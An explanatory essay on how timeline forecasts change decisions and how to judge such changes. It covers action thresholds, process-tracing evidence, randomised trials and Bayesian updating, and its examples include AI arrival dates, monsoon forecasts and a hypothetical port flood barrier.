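# Forecasts of when something will happen that changed decisions, and how to judge whether the changes were justified

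## What it means for a timeline forecast to change a decision

A timeline forecast is a statement, ideally with probabilities, of when an event will happen or when a capability will exist. Physicists have made such forecasts about weapons, epidemiologists about the peak of an epidemic, and cryptographers about when a computer could break today's encryption. These forecasts are in demand among people who have to act before the event. For example, a hospital needs to add beds before an epidemic peaks, and a bank needs to replace its encryption before anyone can break it. Governments, companies and households have at times also acted on timeline forecasts from people with no recognized expertise in the field.

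Two bodies of research help in judging how such forecasts affect decisions. Meteorologists have long studied how much a forecast is worth to its user. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the simplest model of that worth to the early twentieth century. Public policy researchers have studied what officials do with the studies they receive, and their findings are rather discouraging. Neither group focused mainly on events years or decades away, but their methods apply to such forecasts with some adjustment.

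### Distributions and medians

Someone who is unsure of a date can spread probability over many dates and leave some for "never". The distribution has a mode (the most likely date), a median (the date by which the probability reaches 50%) and a spread, which forecasters often give as an 80% interval that leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability. These figures are close together for a storm a few days away, but the ends of the interval can be decades apart for a technology that nobody has built.

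In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay on when AI will transform the world, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI early. Kokotajlo had published a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord expects that almost anyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since reported slightly shorter timelines.

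Planning on the single number does more harm than quoting it. Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. An official who prepares only for the most likely term is ready for only about one case in three. Similarly, a book that needs five years to have any influence would be worthless if 2030 were a deadline, but it keeps between 37% and 50% of its expected value under the full distribution, and an author whose next-best project is half as good might reasonably start writing it.

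A planner needs the probability that the event will happen during the period the plan covers, and seldom needs the median date. Suppose two forecasters both give 2040 as their median date for a rival's new weapon, but one gives a 2% chance that it arrives before 2030 and the other gives 20%. A defence that has to be ready by 2030 may be worth its cost at 20% but not at 2%. The median can also move by five years while the probability for the next three years barely changes, in which case a plan that covers only those three years should barely change either.

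Even a probability distribution over AI arrival dates may be the wrong forecast for a decision. *Timelines to what?*, a post of June 2026, considers a person who can start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree, which would make their later work 40% more useful through 2036. If the deadline for transformative AI is the end of 2033, the job gives seven years of work and the degree gives five years worth 1.4 each, which is also seven. With a distribution instead of a single deadline, the degree narrowly wins. The post then replaces the arrival date with a forecast of when people will make the important decisions about AI, placing 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032 and 20% in 2033–2036. The degree still wins, by 63 points to 60. Finally, the post weights each period by how much one more person's work can change those decisions. The years before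 2029 count triple, because few people are working on the problem yet, and the years after 2036 count a third. The job now wins by about 87 to 60, with no new information about when AI will arrive. The weights are crude, as the post notes, because they come from survey answers to a slightly different question.

People who agree on a probability distribution can therefore disagree about what to do. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risks neglect projects that need five years or more to produce results. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* replied that work aimed at an early arrival transfers fairly well to a late one, but that work aimed at a late arrival transfers less well to an early one. They disagree about how useful different kinds of work are, and a better forecast would not settle that.

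### The action threshold

An action threshold is the probability or date at which a different option becomes the best one. The cost-loss rule gives the simplest version. A precaution costs C, and it avoids a loss L if the event happens. Whoever takes the precaution pays C for certain. Whoever does not take it loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting is the cheaper course when pL is greater than C, that is, when

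p > C / L.

If the cost is 10 and the loss is 100, the threshold is 10%. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) uses the same ratio to explain the rule to users of European weather forecasts.

Suppose a forecast raises the probability from 2% to 5%. The expected loss rises from 2 to 5, well below the cost of 10, so a sensible planner still does nothing even though the probability has more than doubled. A rise from 8% to 12% is proportionally smaller, but it raises the expected loss from 8 to 12, so the planner should now act. The size of a change in someone's beliefs is therefore a poor guide to whether their plans should change. A forecast can also cross the threshold without much being at stake. Acting saves 2 units on average at 12%, compared with 50 at 60%.

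For a timeline forecast, p is the probability that the event happens within the period the precaution covers, so the distribution matters more than its midpoint. L is the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the precaution would prevent only half of a loss of 100, the probability needed to justify acting doubles from 10% to 20%.

Decision-makers have different thresholds for acting. Richardson collects ratios that other researchers estimated for real users of weather forecasts: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If the chance of bad weather is 6%, the raisin growers and orchard owners should protect their crops, but the roads should not be gritted. For five-day forecasts of rain in the winter of 2001–02, Richardson found that a single yes-or-no forecast brought no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6, while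 probabilities helped users across a much wider range. A single date for a new technology has the same defect as a yes-or-no forecast, because whoever picks the date in effect picks one threshold for everybody.

Some choices are the same for every date in the disputed range. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, recommends choosing interventions that hold up across many timelines, and she gives the pause as an example. For someone who accepts her argument, a two-year shift in the median forecast is no reason to choose differently.

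The rule assumes that every consequence can be measured on one numerical scale, that the decision-maker cares only about the average result, and that the probabilities are reliable, so that events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. These assumptions are hard to satisfy with timeline forecasts. Weather services can check their probabilities daily and correct them, but the first atomic bomb was a single event, so forecasts of it can't be checked against hundreds of similar cases.

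It also treats the choice as now or never. Millner and Heyen (2017) describe Anna, who has to place relief supplies for a hurricane due on Friday. On Sunday she makes plans from the current forecast, knowing that a better one will come on Monday and that changing the plans will cost money. Suppose acting today costs 10, acting tomorrow costs 20, and she has a 12% chance of losing 100 if she never acts. If tomorrow's forecast will probably be much the same, she should act today, since waiting would leave her with an expected loss of 12 that isn't worth paying 20 to avoid. But if tomorrow's forecast has a one-in-five chance of being 60% and will otherwise be zero, waiting costs her only 4 on average (a one-in-five chance of paying 20). She should then wait, even though 12% is above today's threshold of 10%. Someone who hears a forecast and does nothing may therefore have understood it and be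 waiting for a better one.

### What a forecast can do

The most demanding kind of effect is a changed decision. Landry, in an article on the use of research by Canadian social scientists, describes the standard measure of "instrumental" use as whether a single study leads its users to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The same test suits forecasts, and it requires comparing what people decided with what they would have decided without the forecast.

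A forecast may change when people act, or on what scale, without changing what they choose to do. A government that already planned to close schools might close them a week sooner, or a company that was already going to replace its encryption might double the budget for the work. These effects are easy to undervalue. In an epidemic that doubles every few days, acting a week sooner can matter more than the choice between two similar policies.

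Some forecasts supply a reason for a choice already made. When decision-makers use research to support a position they already hold, the William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* calls it "political use". The policy scholar Carol Weiss told American evaluators in 1987 that a study claiming to have the one best answer often ends up as ammunition for one side (Weiss, in *Evaluation for Decisions*). An air force that already wants more missiles will welcome an alarming forecast of the enemy's arsenal, whatever the forecast's merits. Such a forecast can still affect the outcome. Weiss thought evidence mattered a good deal where rival groups were evenly matched or important people had not yet taken sides, so a forecast that changed no minds in the ministry might win over undecided legislators.

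Lastly, a forecast may only draw attention. Weiss argued in an earlier paper (1979), summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, that most social research influences policy slowly, as ideas spread among informed people and change which problems they notice. Bad generalisations spread this way as easily as good ones, and sensational work has an advantage. Attention can lead to a decision years later, or to nothing, so press coverage and mentions in speeches are weak evidence that a forecast changed what anyone did.

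Weiss was writing about evaluations of social programmes, and forecasts may fare differently, if only because people notice when a forecast date has passed. But her observation that many decisions never happen at a particular moment largely applies to forecasts too. Officials in several offices take small steps that each close off an option, and nobody sees until afterwards that they made a decision. It is then hard to establish even that the forecast came before the decision.

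### Who counts as a non-specialist

A non-specialist is someone who makes a forecast about a field in which they have no professional standing, even if they are an expert in another. A physicist who predicts the course of an epidemic is a non-specialist. The distinction is less clear when a field has no established experts on the question. Researchers who build AI systems know the technology, but few of them have any training or track record in forecasting it, while a professional forecaster may have both but know less about the technology.

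Outsiders also play different roles, which stories about them often conflate. Some produce their own forecasts. Others check, challenge or promote a specialist's forecast: they redo the arithmetic, ask why an assumption has not changed since last month, or take a neglected estimate to someone with power. The largest group, including most ministers, grant-makers and ordinary citizens, only acts on what it hears. People in this group commonly rely on deference, which means adopting a forecast because of who made it, without assessing the reasons. Deference can be sensible, since a minister cannot learn epidemiology in a week, but the quality of the decision then depends on the choice of whom to believe. When a minister acts well on a specialist's forecast, that is not evidence that outsiders forecast well. Finding an error in a specialist's model does show an outsider's skill at checking, but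 checking is easier than predicting from nothing.

### Two questions for every case

Whether a forecast changed a decision is a separate question from whether the evidence available at the time justified the change of belief. The first depends on what people would have decided without the forecast, and historians and social scientists have tests of causation for assessing this. The second depends on the underlying evidence, meaning the observations and results on which the forecast rested, and on whether the update (the change in someone's probability or expected date) fitted that evidence in direction and size. Bayesian updating, the standard account of how evidence should alter probabilities, makes this idea of fit precise.

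Weather forecasters have long made a similar distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what then happens, from its value, or the benefit people gain by using it in their decisions. Value can rise with no gain in quality. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, concluded that forecasters could make forecasts more valuable just by presenting them in a better form. Value can also fall well short of what quality would allow. *What is the true value of forecasts?* points out that the usual models of forecast value assume statistically sophisticated users who know exactly how well the forecasts perform, so these models give no information about the value that real users obtain.

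A baseless forecast can thus lead to a useful act. Suppose a household faces a 12% chance of a damaging earthquake over the life of its house, and bolting the frame to the foundations is worth the cost if that chance is above 10%. The household has never got round to the work. Then a man with no valid method predicts an earthquake for next December, and the household bolts the frame. The forecast caused the act, and the existing risk made it worthwhile, but the household had no good reason to believe the forecast. If it had acted on the same belief by leaving the state for a month instead, the trip would have been a waste.

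A sound forecast may fail to change a decision because it reaches the wrong office or because acting on it would embarrass somebody. It can also justifiably change people's beliefs without giving them reason to change the plan, as with the rise from 2% to 5%. The outcome is weaker evidence than people suppose of whether a decision was justified. If an event is correctly given a 12% chance, it won't happen 88% of the time, and the precaution will then look like a mistake to anyone who judges by results.

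Both questions apply to eight episodes in which a forecast changed a decision, or someone has claimed that it did: the British and German estimates of the atomic bomb in 1940–1942; the American "missile gap" of 1957–1961; Iben Browning's prediction of an earthquake at New Madrid, Missouri, in 1990; the British government's change of COVID-19 policy in March 2020; the use of forecasts to choose vaccine trial sites that year; the deadlines for replacing encryption that quantum computers may break; the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's estimates of transformative AI from 2016 to 2022; and the AI timelines behind choices of careers, grants and policy in 2025 and 2026. The episodes include successes, failures and disputed cases, because including only successes or only failures would make acting on a bold forecast look wise or foolish regardless of how it usually turns out. Even a mixed set cannot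 provide a success rate, since forecasts that nobody heeded tend to leave no record.

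## How to establish that a forecast changed a decision

Suppose a port authority has long planned to finish a flood barrier by 2040. In March a retired engineer publishes a forecast that puts the chance of a flood closing the port between 2031 and 2040 at 12%. The authority's own staff had assumed 8%. On 14 June the board votes to finish the barrier by 2031, and the engineer tells a newspaper that he changed the board's mind. Nobody can rerun the vote without his forecast, so testing his claim depends on the records and on what other ports did. Someone who starts from the forecast and looks for its influence will usually find some, so it is safer to start from the decision and work back.

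### Working back from the decision

The decision needs a precise description and a date. Anyone can check whether the board moved the completion date from 2040 to 2031, but "the board took flooding more seriously" is too vague to test. The real decision may also have come before the vote. If the authority had signed a contract in February for a barrier to open in 2031, the engineer's forecast came too late to change the decision, whatever happened in June. Where officials make a choice gradually through small steps, as Weiss thought they often do, the decision can be dated to the first commitment that would have been expensive to undo.

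The investigator then looks for the plan in force just before the forecast appeared. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, the political scientist David Collier (2011) recommends taking "good snapshots at a series of specific moments" before analysing any change. A snapshot of the port in February might show, for example, that the old plan already required the board to reconsider the date that summer.

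It also matters who read the forecast, and when. A forecast published in March may not have been seen by anyone on the board by June. Distribution lists, emails and the papers for each meeting can show who had seen it and when, though a board member may have learned of the 12% figure from a newspaper without opening the report.

The next step is to consider what else might explain the vote. A flood had closed a neighbouring port in February, and in April the insurer announced that it would cover less flood damage. The cause that is hardest to separate from a forecast is the evidence behind it. Suppose the engineer worked from tide records that the authority also held, and its staff would have reached 12% themselves by September. The forecast effect is the part of a change in belief or plan that would not have occurred without the forecast, given the evidence already available. In this case,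 the effect would be that the change came three months earlier.

Rival causes can also work together. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with showing that competing explanations need not exclude one another. Suppose that building early costs the port 10 million and that a flood would cost it 80 million. The action threshold is then 12.5%, just above the engineer's 12%. The insurer's announcement raises the port's loss to 100 million and lowers the threshold to 10%, which the engineer's forecast exceeds but the old estimate of 8% does not. The vote is justified only by the forecast and the announcement together, and the date would have stayed at 2040 if either had been missing. If the announcement had raised the loss to 200 million, the threshold would have dropped to 5%, and a board that followed the rule would have built early on the old estimate alone.

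Finally, the investigator compares the port with similar ports that never received the forecast. If several with the same insurer also brought their barriers forward that summer, the engineer's claim looks weak. This comparison can mislead, because people who obtain forecasts differ from people who don't. Roth, Settele and Wohlfart (2022) found in an American survey experiment that people who learned that their own risk of unemployment in a recession was higher wanted an expert's recession forecast more. A port that sought flood forecasts may likewise have had more reason to worry, and might have built early without them.

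### Tests within a single case

Political scientists use the term "process tracing" for testing causal claims within a single case. It depends on diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another. Collier sorts such evidence into four tests, adapting a scheme by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett.

Failing a hoop test eliminates a claim, but passing one supports it only modestly. The engineer's claim that his forecast changed the vote must pass one such test, because the forecast can't have changed the vote unless it reached somebody involved beforehand. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, while failing one weakens it only a little. A working note in which the chief planner uses the engineer's figure to change the date would be a smoking gun, but many boards act on forecasts without anyone writing such a note. Passing or failing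 a straw-in-the-wind test changes the support for a claim only slightly. Doubly decisive tests, which are rare, confirm one explanation and eliminate its rivals.

All four are matters of degree, which likelihood ratios can express. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The hypothesis here is that the board would have kept the 2040 date without the forecast. The probabilities below are invented, and some would be in a real inquiry too, but writing them down lets a critic dispute each one.

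| Evidence | Probability if the forecast changed the decision | Probability if it did not | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record that the forecast reached the board before the vote (hoop) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| A planner's note in May using the 12% to move the date (smoking gun) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| A speech by the chairman after the vote citing the forecast (straw in the wind) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.50 |

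Suppose the investigator first gives the engineer's claim a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, and then multiplies the odds by the ratio for each piece of evidence. If a thorough search finds no sign that the forecast reached the board, the probability falls to about 3%. If the search finds a record that it did, the probability rises only to 39%, because half of all boards in this position would have received the forecast even if it made no difference to them. Finding the planner's note as well raises the probability to about 90%, while searching for the note and not finding it lowers it from 39% to 31%. The chairman's speech, which is the kind of evidence newspapers usually quote, would on its own raise the probability from 39% to 46%.

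The multiplication is valid only if each probability takes account of the evidence already counted, so the 0.02 must be the probability for boards that had received the forecast and were not influenced by it. Treating the speech, the press release and a newspaper report of both as separate pieces of evidence would count the same remark three times.

In practice, hoop and smoking-gun tests are often weaker than their names suggest. Mahoney, another political scientist, notes that when there is considerable doubt about one, it becomes a straw in the wind. If the authority has lost half its emails, a missing record is much weaker evidence than the table implies. If the planner knew that the chairman wanted the barrier early and needed a figure to support it, the note is no longer improbable under the rival explanation, and raising its probability there from 0.02 to 0.15 cuts the ratio from 15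 to 2.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

Plans and minutes written at the time usually deserve the most weight. The people who wrote them did not yet know whether the flood would come or whether the engineer would become famous, so they had less reason to adjust their account of him. Drafts and calculations that nobody expected to publish are even better evidence. Secretaries tidy minutes and boards leave out embarrassing reasons, so a forecast's absence from the minutes is weaker evidence than its presence in a calculation.

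An advance statement of what would change the choice is almost as valuable. If the chairman wrote in January that he would vote to build early if the chance of a flood rose above 10%, he recorded the counterfactual, which minutes often omit, before anyone had a motive to invent it. Such a statement is slightly weaker evidence because people do not always follow their own rules, and because another reason to act may arrive in the same month as the forecast. These statements are scarce for historical decisions, but they take almost no effort to make, and a board that wants to know later whether forecasts were worth buying could record one before each major choice.

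Memoirs are much weaker evidence than both. Blatter, in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, counts "confessions" among the typical observations of process tracing, and only the people involved can describe a conversation that nobody recorded. But they remember it knowing what happened next. After a flood in 2034, board members may recall having listened to the engineer even if they did not. An admission is more credible when it makes its author look worse, such as a former chairman's admission that he never read the forecast he praised.

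Forecasters' own claims of influence are the weakest evidence of the four. The engineer knows that he sent his report and that the date then moved, but he has not seen the other advice the board received. He also benefits from the story and would probably tell it whether or not it was true, so his telling it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. His account can still be useful if it includes details that someone can check, such as the date the planner called him with questions.

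When officials cite a forecast to defend a decision they have already taken, it tends to appear late in the record. They argue for 2031 in internal papers before the forecast exists, then quote the 12% in speeches and press releases but use it in none of their calculations. The forecast's details may also not fit the decision. If the engineer expected most of the danger after 2036, his forecast alone would hardly have led the board to choose 2031, and the expiry of a construction grant that year might explain the date better. If he cuts his estimate to 4% in July, while the board can still cancel cheaply, and nobody asks to reopen the question, the board was probably not relying on his estimate. None of these signs is conclusive, since the engineer could have shown the planner a draft months before publication.

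An investigator should ask separately whether the forecast influenced each person whose vote mattered, because a forecast that only supported what the chairman already wanted may still have persuaded an undecided colleague.

### Experiments with real forecasts

Researchers can more easily establish that a forecast changed a decision if they control who sees which forecast. In the summer of 2017, for *How Do Expectations about the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* (2020), Roth and Wohlfart asked 1,124 Americans in full-time work how likely it was that US GDP would fall in the fourth quarter. They then randomly showed each person one of two real forecasts from a regular survey of professional forecasters, one putting the probability at 35% and the other at 5%. Because the forecasts were assigned at random, Roth and Wohlfart could attribute systematic differences between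 the groups to the figure each group saw.

The median respondent initially estimated 40%, compared with 15% for the median professional. On average, people moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the forecast they saw, which left the two groups about 10 percentage points apart. Two weeks later, among the 737 people who answered again, the shift was about 40% of its original size.

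The effects on behaviour were mixed. A rise of 10 points in the perceived chance of a recession lowered planned growth in spending on food and leisure by 13% of a standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ). It also lowered the likelihood of buying shares over the next two weeks by 5 percentage points, but the purchases were self-reported and there were few buyers (54 in the group that saw the 5% forecast and 41 in the other). Roth and Wohlfart found no significant effect on purchases of durable goods or on actual spending, which they measured imprecisely.

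Respondents in such experiments might merely repeat a number they have just seen or try to please the researchers. Roth and Wohlfart tested for both. Showing people an irrelevant figure of 5%, about immigrants in 1970, did not change their recession estimates, and telling them that the researchers expected optimistic answers had little effect. A more serious limit for attribution is that every respondent saw a forecast, either gloomy or cheerful. Roth and Wohlfart chose this design because seeing any forecast might have side effects, such as making people think about recessions, which should be the same in both groups. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a gloomy forecast compared with a cheerful one, whereas the engineer's claim is about the effect of a forecast compared with none.

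A later trial in India made that comparison with a forecast of a date. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, studied 250 villages in the state of Telangana, where farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will come. Farmers in 100 villages received a forecast about 40 days ahead, farmers in another 100 did not, and those in the remaining 50 were offered insurance. The forecast put the likely start between 11 and 19 June, according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. Farmers who received the forecast had expectations 26% closer to the actual date than those of farmers who did not.

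An earlier version of the paper, *The value of forecasts* (May 2025), reports that farmers' responses to the forecast depended on what they had expected. Those who had expected an early monsoon cut the land they cultivated by 22%, while those who had expected a late one increased it by 21%, though the increase is less certain statistically. Farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast changed nothing. An average over all the farmers would have largely hidden these responses, so there is good reason to establish what people had planned before looking for an effect.

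These farmers had reason to trust the forecast, which had been right to within a week in each of the previous ten years and which a respected agricultural institute helped to deliver. In a non-randomised comparison, Rosenzweig and Udry's *Forecasting Profitability* found that Indian farmers responded more strongly to official monsoon forecasts in areas where the forecasts had more skill, and not at all where they had none. Neither result implies that people will act on a forecast from a stranger with no record.

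Changing the date in a forecast can also have no visible effect. In a March 2024 survey reported in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups among 2,440 American adults that AI would cause large job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The earlier dates generally produced no more worry about jobs than the later ones, and no more support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Seeing any of the dates raised concern about technological unemployment but left policy preferences unchanged. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) notes that the survey did not test how credible people found the forecasts. The survey also measured opinions, which people can keep without consequence, whereas a farmer who ignores a good forecast may lose part of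 a crop.

Randomised trials estimate average effects over many people, so they cannot show what a particular board or cabinet would have done. They can still help with the invented probabilities in the table. If people typically move a third of the way towards a professional's figure, it would be unusual for an official to adopt an outsider's figure outright, and a claim that one did so needs better records. Officials may respond differently from survey respondents, and a few experiments have tested officials directly.

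## How to judge whether a change of belief was justified

Even if the port's records show that the engineer persuaded the board to raise its estimate from 8% to 12%, its members may have been wrong to believe him. He worked from tide records that the authority already held, so whether the change was justified depends on whether he found something in them that the staff had missed.

### Counting evidence once

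Bayes' rule gives the size of a justified update. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival power will have a new weapon within five years, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a newspaper prints satellite photographs of a test site. Such photographs are three times as likely if the rival will have the weapon within five years as if it won't, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability 25%. A month later, a research institute publishes an alarming report based entirely on the same photographs. The official has already counted them, so he should stay at 25%. If he multiplies by three again, the odds become 9 to 9 and the probability 50%. This second increase is unjustified, and if his threshold for action is 40%, it leads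 him to act.

A colleague who had never seen the photographs could reasonably go from 10% to 25% after reading the report, so whether an update was justified depends on what the person already knew.

Decision-makers rarely write down a likelihood ratio, but an investigator can work one out by dividing their new odds by their old odds. The port's move from 8% to 12% implies a ratio of about 1.6, which treats the engineer's analysis as only modestly informative. Someone who moves from 5% to 50% after hearing a forecast has treated that forecast as 19 times as likely to be made if the event is near as if it is not. Few forecasts are that informative. Even an eminent commentator's forecast of disaster has a ratio of 1 if he predicts disaster every year, because he would have made it whether or not disaster was near.

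In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people change their beliefs too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most of a month's news about a distant technology is weak evidence. If the same pattern holds there, people who follow the news closely will change their forecasts too often, and may still change them too little when something decisive happens.

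### Learning from calculation

A change of belief can be justified without a new observation, because people have not worked out everything that their evidence implies. A chess player who thinks for another ten minutes may go from 50% to 95% confident of winning, although no piece has moved. The statistician I. J. Good called a probability that changes through calculation alone a "dynamic probability", and computer chess was one of his main examples.

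Philosophers know a related difficulty as the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But they were already certain of the shift, so its probability was 1 with or without the theory. Learning a fact multiplies a theory's probability by

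(probability of the fact if the theory is true) / (probability of the fact overall),

and here that is 1 divided by 1. On this reading, the shift could not support relativity at all.

A common reply is that physicists learned in 1915 that the new theory implies the shift, and that this logical discovery can count as evidence. In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, Jefferys rejects the problem altogether and argues that Glymour made an elementary error. The dispute is about how to represent the physicists' reasoning, and hardly anyone concludes that they were wrong to be impressed. A forecaster who shows that familiar data have an unnoticed implication can likewise give people a good reason to change their minds.

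Suppose the port engineer notices that the authority moved its tide gauge to a sheltered spot in 1998 and that the staff never corrected for the move. He has no data that the staff lack, but correcting the later readings raises the estimate from 8% to 12%, and the board is right to adopt his estimate. If he instead puts the uncorrected readings through the same formula the staff used and rounds up generously, the board should stay at 8%.

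New analysis usually contains an identifiable step, such as the gauge correction, and leaving it out gives the old answer again. New analysis also tends to change the minds of specialists who already knew the data well, while repetition gives them nothing new to respond to. A repeated argument may have a more senior author or a more vivid scenario than the original, but its references lead back to sources the reader has already counted.

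A forecast is weaker evidence if the analyst would not have published the opposite result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving an alarming answer when the danger is remote. If the analyst chose that model in advance, the likelihood ratio of an alarming answer can be as high as 10. If the analyst instead tries ten independent models of this kind and publishes only the most alarming answer, that answer will be alarming 65% of the time even when the danger is remote, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1.5. Long calculations with many adjustable inputs make this kind of selection easy, even for a sincere analyst. The dispute over Open Philanthropy's biological anchors report, which estimated when transformative AI would arrive partly from the computing power of the human brain, was partly about whether such a calculation justified any update at all.

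### Forecasts that agree

Ten forecasters who agree are more convincing than one, but usually much less than ten times as convincing. They have read the same papers and often each other's forecasts, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then n forecasts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

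independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average, variance being the usual measure of the spread of errors. If each forecast has error variance V, the average of n forecasts has variance V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent forecasts has variance V/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.6, ten forecasts are only as informative as about 1.6 independent ones. Suppose each forecaster's date is typically wrong by 10 years. The average of ten independent dates would be wrong by about 3 years, but the average of these ten is wrong by about 8. Adding ninety more forecasters of the same kind would raise the equivalent number of independent forecasts only to about 1.7, while adding one forecaster whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it by 1.

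Treating forecasts as independent when they are not can greatly inflate the resulting probability. Suppose the starting probability is 10% and each forecast, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ten independent forecasts would raise the probability above 99.9%. If the ten are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, their combined likelihood ratio is roughly 3 to the power 1.6, and the probability rises to about 39%.

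Nobody can measure r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for a technology that has not arrived, because that would take a long record of past errors. But an investigator can try several values. Ten forecasts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones if r is 0.3 and to 1.2 if r is 0.8, so at either value ten are too few for a conclusion that needs five independent forecasts.

Forecasters can also agree because they copy one another. Suppose a technology is equally likely to arrive early or late, and each of ten forecasters has private evidence with a two-in-three chance of pointing to the correct answer. They announce "early" or "late" in turn. Ana and Ben go first, and both have evidence for early, so both announce "early". Carla's evidence points to late, but she can infer what Ana and Ben saw, and their two pieces of evidence outweigh her one, so she announces "early" too. Everyone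 after her is in the same position, so all ten announce "early" whatever their own evidence shows, which is called an information cascade. An observer who understands this should put the chance of an early arrival at 80%, based on Ana's and Ben's evidence alone, but one who treats the ten announcements as independent will put it above 99.9%. If the technology is going to arrive late, there is a one-in-nine chance that Ana and Ben were both misled, and everyone after them will then repeat their mistake.

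The cascade is hard to notice because each person in it behaves sensibly. Deference has the same drawback. When a grant-maker adopts a specialist's forecast, the grant-maker's own forecast adds no new information, and a survey that includes both counts the specialist twice. Publishing probabilities would help, because Carla would have said 67% instead of 80% and shown everyone that her evidence favoured "late". Forecasters can also record what they thought before hearing anyone else's view.

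### Beliefs that move too much

An investigator who does not know a field well enough to judge each change in someone's beliefs can still test the changes as a whole. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a record of the person's probabilities over time. People who often change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. If they keep changing their minds and remain as unsure as before, they are probably reacting to noise.

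For a probability p, the test measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. When a probability changes from p to q, the difference between them is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

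A rational forecaster's probability today is the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, because someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. So p − q is zero on average, and so is the whole expression.

Suppose a forecaster begins at 50%, moves to 70%, 40% and 70%, and reaches 100% when the event happens. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, which add up to 0.31. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, has fallen from 0.25 to zero. The total movement is about a quarter larger than the fall in uncertainty, which could be a sign that the forecaster overreacted to each piece of news.

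This single path proves very little, because movement equals the reduction in uncertainty only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two coin tosses who wants to know whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%, rises to 50% after a head and falls to zero after a tail. The movement is 0.31 and the reduction in uncertainty is 0.19, though the observer has made no mistake. Over the four possible pairs of tosses, the movement averages 0.19. For forecasts that start at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person's total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.1, and they suspect that the true limit is nearer 1.3. A movement of 0.31 is far below both figures. One path can never show that someone's forecasts moved too little.

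The test is more useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to the probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers changed their probabilities 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty they resolved. Among those who made the most forecasts, people who changed them too much in the first half of a year usually did so again in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much.

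A forecaster can pass the test without good judgement, because someone who overlooks an important piece of evidence or starts from a foolish estimate can still update consistently from then on.

### Dates that recede

The test requires the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, such as the end of 2039, but many forecasters publish only a median date. A median that keeps moving later can be a sign of good forecasting, though critics often treat it as a sign of bad forecasting.

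Suppose a forecaster knows that, each year until somebody builds a certain machine, there is a 5% chance that somebody will. In January 2026 her median date for its arrival is 2039. If nobody has built it by January 2036, her median is 2049. She has made no mistake, though people may well complain that her forecast is always 13 years away. Over the same decade, her probability that the machine will arrive by the end of 2039 correctly falls from 51% to 19%.

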